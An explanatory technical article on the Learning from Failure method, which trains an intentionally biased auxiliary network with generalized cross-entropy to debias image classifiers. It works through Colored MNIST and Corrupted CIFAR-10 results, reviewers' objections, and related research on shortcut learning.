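# Learning from failure: debiasing a classifier with an intentionally biased auxiliary network

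## Dataset bias, and training without labels for it

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. Developers collect many pictures labelled with the correct class, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The network can learn any rule that produces this match, including rules the developers didn't intend. If nearly every boat in the collection floats on water, then water in the background predicts the label about as well as the boat does, and the network may rely on the background. Researchers call such a pattern a dataset bias or a spurious correlation, and the misleading property (here the water) a shortcut.

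Shortcuts also occur outside toy problems. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, collect several cases: a network that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, another that recognised wolves by the snow behind them, and a model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays using markers specific to each hospital, because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. They also point out that the field has split into communities that use different names for the problem and mostly cite their own work. These names include shortcut learning, simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.

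Many remedies require someone to identify the shortcut and label it in the training images. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) proposed a method, LfF, that doesn't need these labels. It trains one network to rely on the shortcut as heavily as possible and uses that network's errors to guide the training of a second. They developed it largely on a dataset of coloured digits, where the problem is also easiest to see.

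### Coloured digits

MNIST is a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Nam and colleagues' version of Colored MNIST adds colour to these images. They drew ten RGB values at random and used the same ten in every experiment. Each value is the centre of a three-dimensional Gaussian colour distribution with a small spread, so two images of the "same" colour differ slightly in shade. They paired each distribution with one digit; for example, sevens might get green. In 95, 98, 99 or 99.5% of the 60,000 training images, depending on the experiment, the digit takes a colour from its own distribution, and in the rest it takes one from the other nine.

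At 99%, 59,400 images have a colour that matches the digit and 600 do not. There are ninety ways to mismatch ten digits and ten colours, so each mismatch, such as a seven in the colour of the threes, appears only six or seven times on average, while each matching pair appears nearly six thousand times.

The target attribute is the property that the classifier should predict, here the digit. The bias attribute is another property that matches the label in most training samples but does not define the class, here the colour. A green seven is a bias-aligned sample (some papers write "bias-guiding"), because the colour alone would classify it correctly. A seven in any other digit's colour is a bias-conflicting sample, because the colour alone would give the wrong answer. An aligned sample is a valid picture of a seven, but the network can classify it correctly without using the shape.

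Nam and colleagues call a dataset biased if some attribute a_b other than the target y satisfies H(y | a_b) ≈ 0 and a decision rule unintended by the developers can use it. H is conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the label that remains once a_b is known. For ten equally common digits, the uncertainty is 3.32 bits before the colour is known (a fair coin toss has one bit). In the 99% version, knowing the colour cuts it to about 0.11 bits.

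### What ordinary training does with them

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so that every value is positive and they add up to 1.

Cross-entropy (CE), the standard loss for classification, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99, about 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all training samples, which is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

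Conflicting samples lose their influence when the loss is averaged. A network that spreads its probability evenly over ten digits has an average loss of 2.30. On the 99% dataset, a network that ignores shape, gives 99% probability to the digit paired with the colour, and splits the last 1% among the other nine has an average loss of about 0.08. Most of the further reduction in loss from learning shapes would come from the 600 conflicting images in 60,000, or two or three in each of Nam and colleagues' training batches of 256.

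The network relies on colour because colour is easier to learn than shape. The arithmetic above does not explain this, since shape would reduce the loss just as well. When the roles were reversed, with colour as the target and the digit as the misleading cue, the same correlation did almost no harm.

When the target was the digit, the colour bias greatly reduced accuracy. Nam and colleagues trained a small network (three hidden layers of 100 units each, 100 passes through the data) on the 99% version and tested it on images whose colour carries no information about the digit. Averaged over three runs, it got 50.34% right, compared with 96.41% when trained on a set without the colour bias. So the network can learn to read digits, but the biased training set didn't require it to.

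### Which accuracy to report

Both of those figures come from a test set that Nam and colleagues built with the same number of images for every combination of digit and colour. Accuracy on such a set, where target and bias attributes are uncorrelated, is called unbiased accuracy. Ten of the hundred combinations are aligned. With those removed, leaving only conflicting samples, the ordinarily trained network scored 44.83%.

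The network gets practically every aligned image right, so its unbiased accuracy should be about one tenth of 100% plus nine tenths of 44.83%, or 50.35%, which matches the reported figure to within rounding. A classifier that used only colour would score about 10% on the unbiased set and zero on the conflicting samples, so ordinary training does teach the network something about shapes, but far too little.

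Developers would see none of this if they tested on a random part of their own collection, as is usual. That part would also be 99% aligned, and the same network would score about 99.4% on it. The table compares the accuracies that Nam and colleagues measured with the score each network would get on a test set as biased as its training set. The last column is a calculation that assumes every aligned image is classified correctly.

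| Aligned share of training images | Conflicting images among 60,000 | Accuracy on conflicting samples | Unbiased accuracy | Expected accuracy on an equally biased test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3,000 | 75.17% | 77.63% | 98.8% |
| 98% | 1,200 | 58.13% | 62.29% | 99.2% |
| 99% | 600 | 44.83% | 50.34% | 99.4% |
| 99.5% | 300 | 28.15% | 35.34% | 99.6% |

The values in the last column rise as those in the previous two columns fall. A developer who looked only at the biased test set would choose the worst of the four classifiers.

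A third measure, worst-group accuracy, is common on datasets with few combinations of target and bias attribute. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) treats each combination as a group and reports the lowest accuracy over all groups. Its Waterbirds dataset pastes photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto water or land backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Ordinary training reached 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% in the worst group. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task was to predict hair colour, with gender as the misleading cue. Ordinary training reached 94.8% on average and 41.1% in the worst group.

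Checking training accuracy group by group would not have helped, because it was at least 99.9% in every group. The networks had fitted the rare training images but learned nothing from them that carried over to new ones.

CelebA's test set is itself unbalanced, with 180 blond men and 9,767 women who are not blond (*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, 2026). A classifier could get every blond man wrong and lose less than two points of overall accuracy. Nam and colleagues therefore compute accuracy separately for each combination of hair color and gender and average the results, which gives an unbiased accuracy without a balanced test set.

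The mean accuracy over groups can be decent even when one group does very badly, which the minimum would show. On Colored MNIST, though, the minimum would be noisy because it would be taken over a hundred groups of roughly a hundred test images each. Some recent work also checks for corrections that help the conflicting groups at the expense of images the classifier already got right. For example, *Inference Dynamics* (2026) reports accuracy on aligned samples alongside worst-group accuracy.

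Comparing numbers across papers takes some care, because several datasets have nearly the same name. In the earlier version from *Learning Not to Learn* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2018), each training digit's colour is drawn from a distribution around that digit's mean colour. The width of the distribution sets the strength of the bias, and there is no fixed share of conflicting images. Another Colored MNIST, described in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), has only two classes (digits below five and the rest), two colours, and labels flipped at random a quarter of the time. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) reports that on BiasedMNIST, another similar dataset, ordinary training still reaches 88.9% accuracy when 99% of the training images are aligned. That is nearly forty points higher than on the version described here, at the same nominal level of bias.

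### Labels for the shortcut, and what stands in for them

If the colour of every training image is recorded, the conflicting samples are easy to find because their colour and digit disagree. The simplest fix is to give them more weight in training. In their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) call this the easiest setting and note that even naive reweighting can work well.

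The standard method of this kind is group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst-performing group instead of the average loss. Roughly, it computes each group's loss, updates the network on samples from the group with the highest loss, and repeats. Sagawa and colleagues found that a large network can fit every training image, which leaves no group with any loss to minimise. On CelebA, plain Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%, the same as ordinary training. Adding a much stronger penalty on large network weights, which stops the network from fitting every image, raised it to 86.7%. Methods without labels are now usually compared with Group DRO, because it indicates how much the labels help.

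As Nam and colleagues point out, annotators need a clear understanding of a bias to label it, and discovering one can be a research project of its own. For example, researchers had to synthesise images that separated texture from shape to establish that networks trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, rely more on texture. Delzer and Bender found manual annotation often infeasible. They tried clustering images automatically by the regions that drove the network's decision, but this method had trouble with complex features and very small groups. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) lists other ways to infer the missing labels: from the samples that a first network misclassifies, from clusters in a network's internal representations, or from an estimator trained on a few labelled samples. LfF is closely related to the approach based on misclassified samples.

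Something has to replace the labels, though, because the data alone cannot determine which feature the classifier should use. If all sevens were green and nothing else was, no amount of training data would show whether the task was to name the digit or the colour. Mucsányi and colleagues treat that case as impossible to solve without further information.

LfF relies on two assumptions to get around this. The training set must contain at least some samples that conflict with the bias, and the network must learn the shortcut before it learns the target. Nam and colleagues describe the second as a yes/no kind of knowledge. A developer has to judge whether the bias behaves this way, but need not label any images for it or say what the bias is. This judgment takes much less work than annotation, but the answer may be no.

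A method can train on 60,000 images without group labels and still depend on a few hundred labelled images for tuning. *Just Train Twice* (2021), which likewise upweights the errors of a first network, uses no group labels in training but assumes a small validation set with group labels for choosing settings such as the learning rate. According to *Spread Spurious Attribute* (2022), this use of labelled samples is critical to worst-group performance. Delzer and Bender found such tuning unreliable when the validation set had very few conflicting samples.

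Nam and colleagues train two networks side by side on the same batches of images. The biased network, f_B, uses a modified loss that gives the most influence to images it already classifies correctly with high probability. This reinforces whatever it learns first, in this case colour, and it ends up close to random guessing on conflicting images. The debiased network, f_D, uses ordinary cross-entropy with a weight on each image, which is large when f_B's loss on the image is high relative to f_D's. Green sevens soon get small weights and red ones get large weights. The method uses f_B's errors in place of colour labels, which neither network receives. After training, the developers discard f_B and keep f_D.

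## Why a network learns the shortcut first

The errors of f_B can stand in for colour labels only if they fall mostly on conflicting samples. Nam and colleagues expect this for three reasons:

1. A shortcut harms a classifier only if it is easier to learn than the target.
2. A network fits whatever is easier earlier in training.
3. Early in training, aligned samples therefore have low losses and conflicting samples have high ones, so the loss can separate them.

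The argument could also cover shortcuts that nobody has identified, because nothing in it is specific to colour. But it depends heavily on what "easier" means. If the only evidence that a shortcut is easy is the damage it does, the first claim is true by definition and predicts nothing.

### Swapping the target and the shortcut

Nam and colleagues tested the first claim by swapping the roles of the two attributes. On Colored MNIST, they trained one network to classify digits and another to classify colour, with the digit matching the colour label in 99% of the second network's images.

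They did the same on Corrupted CIFAR-10, a version of CIFAR-10, which is a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. Each of the 50,000 training images gets one of ten corruptions, and most images of the same kind of object get the same one. The first version uses effects such as snow, fog, changed contrast and JPEG compression. The second uses four kinds of noise, five kinds of blur, and a tenth option that leaves the image unchanged.

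The table gives accuracy on unbiased test images. The relative drop is the accuracy lost through biased training, as a share of the accuracy after unbiased training.

| Dataset | Target | Bias attribute | Biased training | Unbiased training | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Digit | Colour | 50.34% | 96.41% | 47.79% |
| Colored MNIST | Colour | Digit | 99.97% | 100.0% | 0.03% |
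| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | Object | Corruption | 22.72% | 80.00% | 71.60% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | Corruption | Object | 98.34% | 99.62% | 1.28% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, second version | Object | Corruption | 21.07% | 79.65% | 73.56% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, second version | Corruption | Object | 98.64% | 99.80% | 1.16% |

Nam and colleagues call a bias malignant if training on the biased dataset lowers accuracy on the unbiased test set, compared with training on data without the bias. Otherwise, they call it benign. They also count the losses of about 1% in the table as benign.

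The networks used colour both when it was the target and when it was the misleading cue. The correlation was equally strong in both cases, so its strength can't explain why the networks were misled in only one. Reliability can't explain it either, because the target matches the label in every training image and the bias attribute matches it in only 99% of them. A network that relied on the more reliable cue would always learn the target.

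Nam and colleagues conclude that colour is easier to learn than digits. But they infer this from the same experiment they use it to explain. Two later studies measured ease of learning in other ways.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on images in which several cues predict the label perfectly. In one training set, every image in a class has the same colour, shape, scale and orientation. They then tested the networks on images in which the cues disagree, to see which cue their predictions followed. A plain feedforward network, a ResNet (a common deep image network) and a Vision Transformer (which processes an image as a sequence of patches) all relied almost completely on colour, though the ResNet also picked up some of the other cues. On photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. The ranking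 barely changed over ten random initialisations.

Scimeca and colleagues use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of a cue's shortest possible description, to explain why networks rely on some cues before others. Far more settings of a network's weights implement simple rules than complicated ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule. Their estimates of each cue's complexity correlated well with the order in which the networks relied on the cues. Complexity can therefore define which cue is "easier" without reference to whether the cue harms the classifier.

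Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated how reliably a feature indicates the label (predictivity) from how easily a network can extract it from the input (availability). They generated data with two hidden features, a core feature that indicated the label correctly 90% of the time and a shortcut that did so at most as often. They made the shortcut more available by scaling up its signal in the input, and compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data. When the two features were equally predictive, the networks over-relied on the more available one. When the shortcut's signal was scaled up enough, they relied on it even when it was less predictive.

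Hermann and colleagues found the same with images of a circle and a square, where each object's colour was one of the features. A ResNet relied too much on the larger object's colour even when that colour was the less reliable cue. They suggest this may be why networks use backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the object does.

### How the losses move during training

Nam and colleagues also plotted the training loss separately for aligned and conflicting samples. With a malignant bias, the loss on aligned samples quickly fell almost to zero. The loss on conflicting samples rose at first and began to fall only when the aligned loss was near zero. The gap was largest early in training. With a benign bias, the two curves were almost indistinguishable.

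The loss on the conflicting images rises, even though their labels are correct, because the network learns to predict the digit from the colour. Suppose training takes the network from even guessing to the colour-only rule described earlier, with 99% on the digit paired with the colour. The loss on a green seven drops from 2.30 to 0.01. For a seven in the threes' colour, the probability of the correct answer falls to about 0.001, so the loss rises from 2.30 to 6.80.

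The later fall happens because of how cross-entropy weights images. Training raises the score of each image's correct class with a weight of 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that class. At the start this weight is about 0.9 for every image, so the 59,400 aligned images together have 99 times the influence of the 600 conflicting ones. Once the network uses only colour, the weight is 0.01 for each aligned image and almost 1 for each conflicting image. The totals are 594 and 599, so the conflicting images now have about as much influence as the aligned ones.

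A network can reduce its loss on the conflicting samples by memorising them one by one rather than learning the target well, as the Waterbirds and CelebA networks did when they fitted their rare training images without improving on new ones.

Nam and colleagues connect their curves to earlier work on memorisation. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues replaced the labels of 20% to 80% of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 with random ones. Large networks can fit such data completely, but only by memorising the randomly labelled images. Validation accuracy on clean images peaked before training accuracy became high, and then declined. The networks had first learned the patterns that the correctly labelled images share, and then memorised the random labels.

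"A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks" reports that some images are easy or hard regardless of the training run. In its experiment, 100 networks were trained for a single pass through the data, each with a different initialisation and order of images. Many real images were classified correctly in nearly every run or wrongly in nearly every run. When the images were replaced with random noise, the differences between samples were about what chance would produce. This supports using early loss as a signal, because the loss reflects something about the sample as well as the randomness of a single run.

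*Memorization in deep learning*, a 2024 survey, also concludes that networks mostly learn patterns early in training and mostly memorise later. Its explanation is that samples sharing a pattern push the weights in the same direction, while the updates from mislabelled samples may cancel out.

Arpit and colleagues' result shows that networks fit widely shared patterns before exceptions. Their late samples have wrong labels, which a network can fit only by memorising them. A red seven, however, has a correct label and shares its shape with thousands of green sevens, so a network that learned shapes would fit both. Colour and shape are both widely shared patterns, and the result doesn't show which a network learns first. It also implies that mislabelled images have high early losses, just as conflicting ones do.

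### Making the shortcut cleaner

If a network learns the shortcut first because it is easier, a more distinct shortcut should lower unbiased accuracy further. Nam and colleagues tested this at four levels of distinctness, with 99% of the training images aligned. On Colored MNIST they reduced the random variation in shade around each colour, from a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.005, and on Corrupted CIFAR-10 they made the corruptions more severe. The table shows the unbiased accuracy of ordinarily trained networks.

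| Level | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | Corrupted CIFAR-10, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least distinct) | 50.97% | 35.37% | 32.00% |
| 2 | 50.92% | 29.30% | 27.62% |
| 3 | 49.66% | 26.44% | 22.14% |
| 4 (most distinct) | 50.34% | 22.72% | 20.71% |

Only the CIFAR columns show the expected trend, although Nam and colleagues read these results as support for their premise. On Colored MNIST, accuracy stayed near 50% throughout. Colour was probably already about as easy to learn as it could be at the first level, because the ten colours are random points in RGB space. If the channels run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a spread of 0.05 leaves most of them far apart.

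A more severe corruption in the CIFAR experiment is easier to recognise, but it also makes the object harder to recognise, as Nam and colleagues note when they describe the dataset. Either effect, or both, could explain why accuracy falls as severity rises. Training a network on unbiased data at each severity would help separate the two effects, but they report that comparison only for the most severe level, where the network reached 80.00%. The experiment does fit a weaker version of the claim, that the harm depends on how easy the shortcut is relative to the target.

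The first figure in the middle column is also doubtful. Nam and colleagues report 44.23% accuracy on the conflicting images for that network. Those images make up nine tenths of the unbiased test set, so unbiased accuracy should be at least 39.8% even if the network got every aligned image wrong, but they report 35.37%. The decline from the second level to the fourth doesn't depend on this figure, and the second version of the dataset shows a similar decline.

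### What a developer has to know

In the published NeurIPS reviews of Nam and colleagues' paper, one reviewer objected strongly to the claim that LfF works without knowledge of the bias. The reviewer pointed out that a network learns colour faster than digits, but whether colour is unwanted depends on the task. For someone building a colour classifier, the digit is the nuisance. A developer who uses LfF must therefore know that the quickly learned cue is the unwanted one. The reviewer added that the researchers had evaluated the method on pairs of attributes chosen by people, so their design decisions could have been influenced by those biases.

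In a reply published by NeurIPS, Nam and colleagues said they did not claim that LfF was free of human knowledge. LfF requires knowing whether the network learns the bias first. They agreed to describe this more clearly, and the final paper does. They also explained that they copied one constant in f_B's loss from the paper that introduced that loss, and chose all other settings by training an ordinary network without regard to the bias.

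The reviewer accepted this. Another reviewer still recommended acceptance but lowered their score to 7, mainly because of the claims about supervision. The meta-reviewer, who summarised the decision on Nam and colleagues' paper, nevertheless called LfF the "first successful unsupervised method" for such biases.

The reviewer was right about the substance, and the yes/no question contains two judgments. The first is that the fast cue is unwanted, which depends on the classifier's purpose and can't be measured from the training data. The second is that the unwanted cue is learned faster. A developer could in principle check this, but Nam and colleagues' loss curves required knowing which images conflicted with the shortcut. Without that information, a developer sees some images with high early losses and can't tell whether they conflict with a shortcut, have wrong labels or are just unusual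 pictures of their class.

Learning from Failure treats colour as the undesired attribute in its experiments because, according to the reply, an ordinary network learns colour more easily than the digit. This is a reasonable way to build a test, but it selects cases in which the premise holds, so good results on such benchmarks can't show how often it holds for biases in real data collections.

Another reviewer doubted that "malignant" and "benign" are properties of a bias, because the same bias might be harmful with one architecture, learning rate, number of epochs or amount of data and harmless with another. The reviewer suspected that the real division was between texture-like cues such as colour, which tend to be malignant, and shapes, which tend to be benign.

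Nam and colleagues answered that they define malignancy for a given setup, not as a global property. They said that "easier" means learned early in training, and accepted the reviewer's "learned more thoroughly" as an alternative. With that meaning, the second step of their argument, that networks fit easier things earlier, is true by definition. It remains to be tested whether the harmful shortcuts are the ones that networks learn early. To support this claim, they repeated the loss-curve experiment on 3D Shapes, a set of rendered scenes, using object scale and wall hue, and reported that the pattern held. They suggested that image networks learn local patterns more readily than high-level concepts. The first reviewer still found such descriptions too vague.

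The difference between texture and shape can't fully explain which feature a network uses. In Hermann and colleagues' experiment with circles and squares, both features were colours, and changing only the size of the objects changed which one the network used.

### How far the setup matters

Later work has confirmed that the harm depends on the setup. Hermann and colleagues found little shortcut bias in linear models, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units produced a bias, which grew with depth. They also analysed very wide two-layer networks mathematically and found no bias towards available features in linear networks, but a clear bias in networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged.

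The activation function (the nonlinear step inside each unit) also affects which features a network relies on. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes an experiment on images that combine an MNIST digit with a CIFAR photograph. A network with ReLU units relied mostly on the simple digits. Replacing ReLU with learned activation functions could shift this reliance towards either part of the image, but with enough training the network again relied mainly on the simple features.

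The optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, has a similar influence. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight. On artificial data where the best decision boundary bends and depends on two features, plain gradient descent learned a straight boundary that used one feature, while Adam learned a bent one that used both. Adam also outperformed SGD on six benchmarks with spurious correlations, including Waterbirds and CelebA.

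Nam and colleagues used Adam in all their experiments, and their ordinary network still lost almost half its accuracy on Colored MNIST, so Adam may have softened the effect but didn't remove it. The order in which networks favour cues looks more stable than the amount of harm, since Scimeca and colleagues found nearly the same ranking in three very different architectures. A developer can therefore reasonably guess that a network will learn colour before shape, but whether a subtler bias is malignant may depend on the network and how it is trained.

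### When shortcut and target are learned together

Two papers from June 2026 give theoretical support for the claim about order. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) reports that the part of a network's output due to the spurious feature converges much faster than the part due to the core feature. It also proves, for a simplified model of very wide networks, that the spurious feature is learned faster at the start if

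β^s (2α − 1) > β^c.

Here β^s and β^c are the strengths of the spurious and core features, and α is the share of samples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. If α is 0.99, the factor in brackets is 0.98, so the spurious feature needs to be only about 2% stronger than the core feature. If α is 0.75, it must be more than twice as strong. If α is 0.5, the spurious feature carries no information about the label and has no head start. The condition combines the relative ease of learning suggested by the CIFAR experiment with the strength of the correlation.

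*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a related result for a task in which the label depends on whether two inputs agree, so that neither input is informative alone. The paper nevertheless lists the idea that spurious features are learned faster among the "tenuous assumptions" on which debiasing methods are often based. Its proof covers one model and doesn't show that real datasets behave the same way.

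Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, provide the most direct challenge and name LfF among the methods it affects. Their inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. One block determines the core feature, which sets the label, and another determines a shortcut that usually agrees with the label. They can set the complexity of each feature and the strength of the correlation separately. They mainly trained small two-layer networks on an unlimited supply of fresh data and measured how long the networks took to learn the core feature.

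In one family of tasks, each feature is a parity, the product of all the values in its block. A longer block makes the parity much harder to learn. When the shortcut's block had four values and the core feature's had ten, the networks learned the shortcut well before the core feature, as the premise predicts. Simpler shortcuts delayed the core feature more, but even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature delayed it substantially. The strength of the correlation between the shortcut and the label had little effect on the delay up to a threshold, beyond which the delay grew sharply.

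With unlimited data, the networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even at a correlation strength of 0.99. When data was limited, the delay did lasting harm. Qiu and colleagues found that the units that had learned the shortcut kept it, while other units gradually learned the core feature. The loss on conflicting samples may therefore fall late because the network learns a second rule while keeping the shortcut.

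The other family uses staircase functions, such as the sign of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, in which learning the easy part x₁ helps the network learn the harder part x₁x₂. Both the shortcut and the core feature have an easy first step, so the networks learned them concurrently. Qiu and colleagues conclude that training generally does not separate cleanly into a shortcut phase and a core phase, and they give a counterexample in which methods that depend on this separation fail completely. They consider staircases closer to real data than parities because the loss curves for staircases look more like those for real data.

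The third step of the argument is weaker when parts of the target are as easy to learn as the shortcut, even if the first two steps hold and the shortcut is easier overall. For example, some animals might be recognisable by a simple outline and others only by fine details. A network that had learned both the background and the simple outlines would classify some conflicting images correctly, and their losses would be as low as those of many aligned images. Colored MNIST is a favourable case for the argument because its ten distinct colours are much easier to learn than the digits' shapes.

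A network may not end up relying on the feature it learns first. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that ResNets trained on images of single objects learned colour first but ended up relying on shape. A developer who took the early learning of colour as proof that it was doing harm would be wrong about these networks.

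## Training a network to rely on the shortcut

LfF needs f_B to learn the shortcut and as little else as possible. Ordinary training with cross-entropy doesn't produce such a network, because the conflicting images gain influence over training once the network has learned colour. The network then starts to fit those images, so its errors no longer identify them.

Nam and colleagues therefore train f_B with generalized cross-entropy (GCE). *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) introduced this loss for training sets that contain wrong labels.

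### A loss designed for wrong labels

Cross-entropy is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the labelled class, and its slope is −1/p. The slope is a hundred times steeper at p = 0.01 than at p = 1, so the images the network gets most wrong have the most influence on training. This is useful when every label is correct. But if a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", a good network gives "dog" a low probability, so cross-entropy gives the most weight to the mislabelled image.

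The linear loss 1 − p has the same slope for every image. (It is half the mean absolute error, or MAE, between the network's output and the label.) It also tolerates random labelling errors, as Zhang and Sabuncu explain with a result from earlier work. Suppose a share η of the images carry a wrong label, picked at random from the other classes, and there are c classes in all. Let L be an image's loss under its true label. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the linear losses under all c possible labels always add up to c − 1. The average loss under a wrong label is therefore 1 − L/(c − 1), and the expected loss for the image is

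(1 − η)L + η(1 − L/(c − 1)) = (1 − ηc/(c − 1))L + η.

With ten classes and 40% wrong labels, this comes to about 0.56L + 0.4. Minimising it also minimises L, so the wrong labels don't move the optimum. This doesn't hold for cross-entropy, because its losses over all labels don't add up to a constant.

The linear loss is hard to train with, though. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, Zhang and Sabuncu's network reached at most 38.29% test accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data. The same network trained with cross-entropy reached 39.92% after seven passes.

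GCE lies between the two losses:

GCE = (1 − p^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1.

The GCE loss, (1 − p^q)/q, equals the linear loss 1 − p at q = 1 and approaches cross-entropy, −ln p, as q approaches 0. When q is small, p^q = e^(q ln p) is close to 1 + q ln p, so the numerator is close to −q ln p, and dividing by q leaves −ln p. For example, at p = 0.1 and q = 0.01, GCE is 2.28 and cross-entropy is 2.30.

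The slope of GCE with respect to p is −p^(q−1), which equals p^q times the slope of cross-entropy. The same factor carries through to every weight in the network:

gradient of GCE = p^q × gradient of CE.

Zhang and Sabuncu tested the loss on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels replaced at random. The network reached 81.88% accuracy with cross-entropy, 67.00% with MAE and 87.13% with GCE at q = 0.7. They also tracked the average probability that the network gave to the wrong labels in its training set. With cross-entropy, this probability was small at first and rose quickly as the network began to memorise those labels, while with GCE it stayed much lower. They chose q = 0.7 as a compromise between noise resistance and training speed, and Nam and colleagues adopted this value.

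### How an early preference reinforces itself

The table shows how GCE with q = 0.7 treats an image at different values of p. The last two columns show how strongly training raises the score of the correct class, which is 1 − p for cross-entropy and p^q(1 − p) for GCE.

| p | CE loss | GCE loss | Factor p^q | Strength under CE | Strength under GCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
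| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.14 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.37 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

Under cross-entropy, an image has more influence on training the worse the network does on it. Under generalized cross-entropy (GCE), an image's influence is proportional to p^q(1 − p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the image's label. Setting the derivative to zero gives q(1 − p) = p, so influence peaks at p = q/(1 + q), or about 0.41 for q = 0.7. Below that point, images lose influence as the network gets them more wrong.

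GCE gives more weight to images that the network already classifies well, as Nam and colleagues describe, but only relative to other images. The factor p^q never exceeds 1, so GCE doesn't raise any image's gradient above its cross-entropy value. It leaves the gradients of easy images almost unchanged and shrinks those of images that the network gets badly wrong. The overall shrinkage probably matters little in LfF, because the Adam optimiser rescales the steps.

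At the start of training f_B on the 99% version of Colored MNIST, every image has the same strength, 0.18, so the aligned images dominate as they do under cross-entropy. The two losses differ once f_B follows the colour-only rule described earlier. The aligned images then have a total strength of about 590 and the conflicting images about 5, a ratio of 115 to 1, whereas under cross-entropy the two totals were almost equal.

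With GCE, the conflicting images would not contribute as much gradient as the aligned images until the network's probability for the correct label on aligned images was within about a billionth of 1. Before that point, nearly all of the gradient comes from the aligned images, whose colour already predicts the label, and it makes the network more confident in colour.

GCE reinforces whichever feature first raises p on many images, whether or not that feature is colour. If shape were easier to learn than colour, f_B would become a good digit classifier and its errors would not pick out the conflicting images. Training f_B with GCE therefore assumes that the network learns the shortcut first. GCE also gives little weight to images that are hard for other reasons, such as wrong labels. Zhang and Sabuncu used this low weighting to make a network ignore mislabelled images, whereas LfF uses it to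 find correctly labelled images that f_D should learn from.

Zhang and Sabuncu's experiments also suggest that f_B might be harder to keep biased if the conflicting samples all share one pattern. When they relabelled 40% of the images in certain classes as one other class, such as trucks as automobiles, GCE reached 76.74% accuracy on CIFAR-10, below cross-entropy's 80.11%. They suspect that the network became confident in the wrong labels because the confused classes look alike. Errors that follow a pattern are easier to learn than scattered ones. Colored MNIST is close to the scattered case, because its conflicting images are spread over ninety combinations of digit and colour.

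### What happens without GCE

Nam and colleagues tested how much GCE contributes by training f_B with ordinary cross-entropy and leaving the rest of LfF unchanged. The table gives accuracy on unbiased test images, averaged over three runs, when 99% of the training images are aligned.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | LfF with CE-trained f_B | LfF with GCE-trained f_B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 50.34% | 49.90% | 74.01% |
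| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | 22.72% | 25.15% | 41.37% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, second version | 20.71% | 22.90% | 41.29% |

Without GCE, the improvement over ordinary training disappears entirely on Colored MNIST and shrinks from roughly twenty points to about two on the CIFAR datasets.

Nam and colleagues' explanation is that a CE-trained network partly learns the target. In their learning curves on Colored MNIST, both the CE-trained and GCE-trained biased networks reach 100% accuracy on aligned images. On conflicting images, the CE-trained network reaches about 50%, while the GCE-trained one stays close to random guessing. An f_B that recognises half of the conflicting digits gives many of them low losses, so f_D doesn't concentrate on them.

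This explanation fits the CIFAR results less well. An ordinarily trained network gets only 14.24% of the conflicting test images right on the first version of the dataset and 12.11% on the second, not far above the 10% expected from random guessing. By that measure it is already strongly biased, yet it still works poorly as f_B.

A second cause is probably that LfF weights each image by f_B's share of the two networks' combined loss. If both networks minimise cross-entropy on the same batches, their losses on any image stay similar, and every weight stays near one half. Training with equal weights is the same as ordinary training, which would explain why the first two columns of the table are so close. GCE makes the networks diverge because f_B's loss on the conflicting images stays high while f_D can reduce its own.

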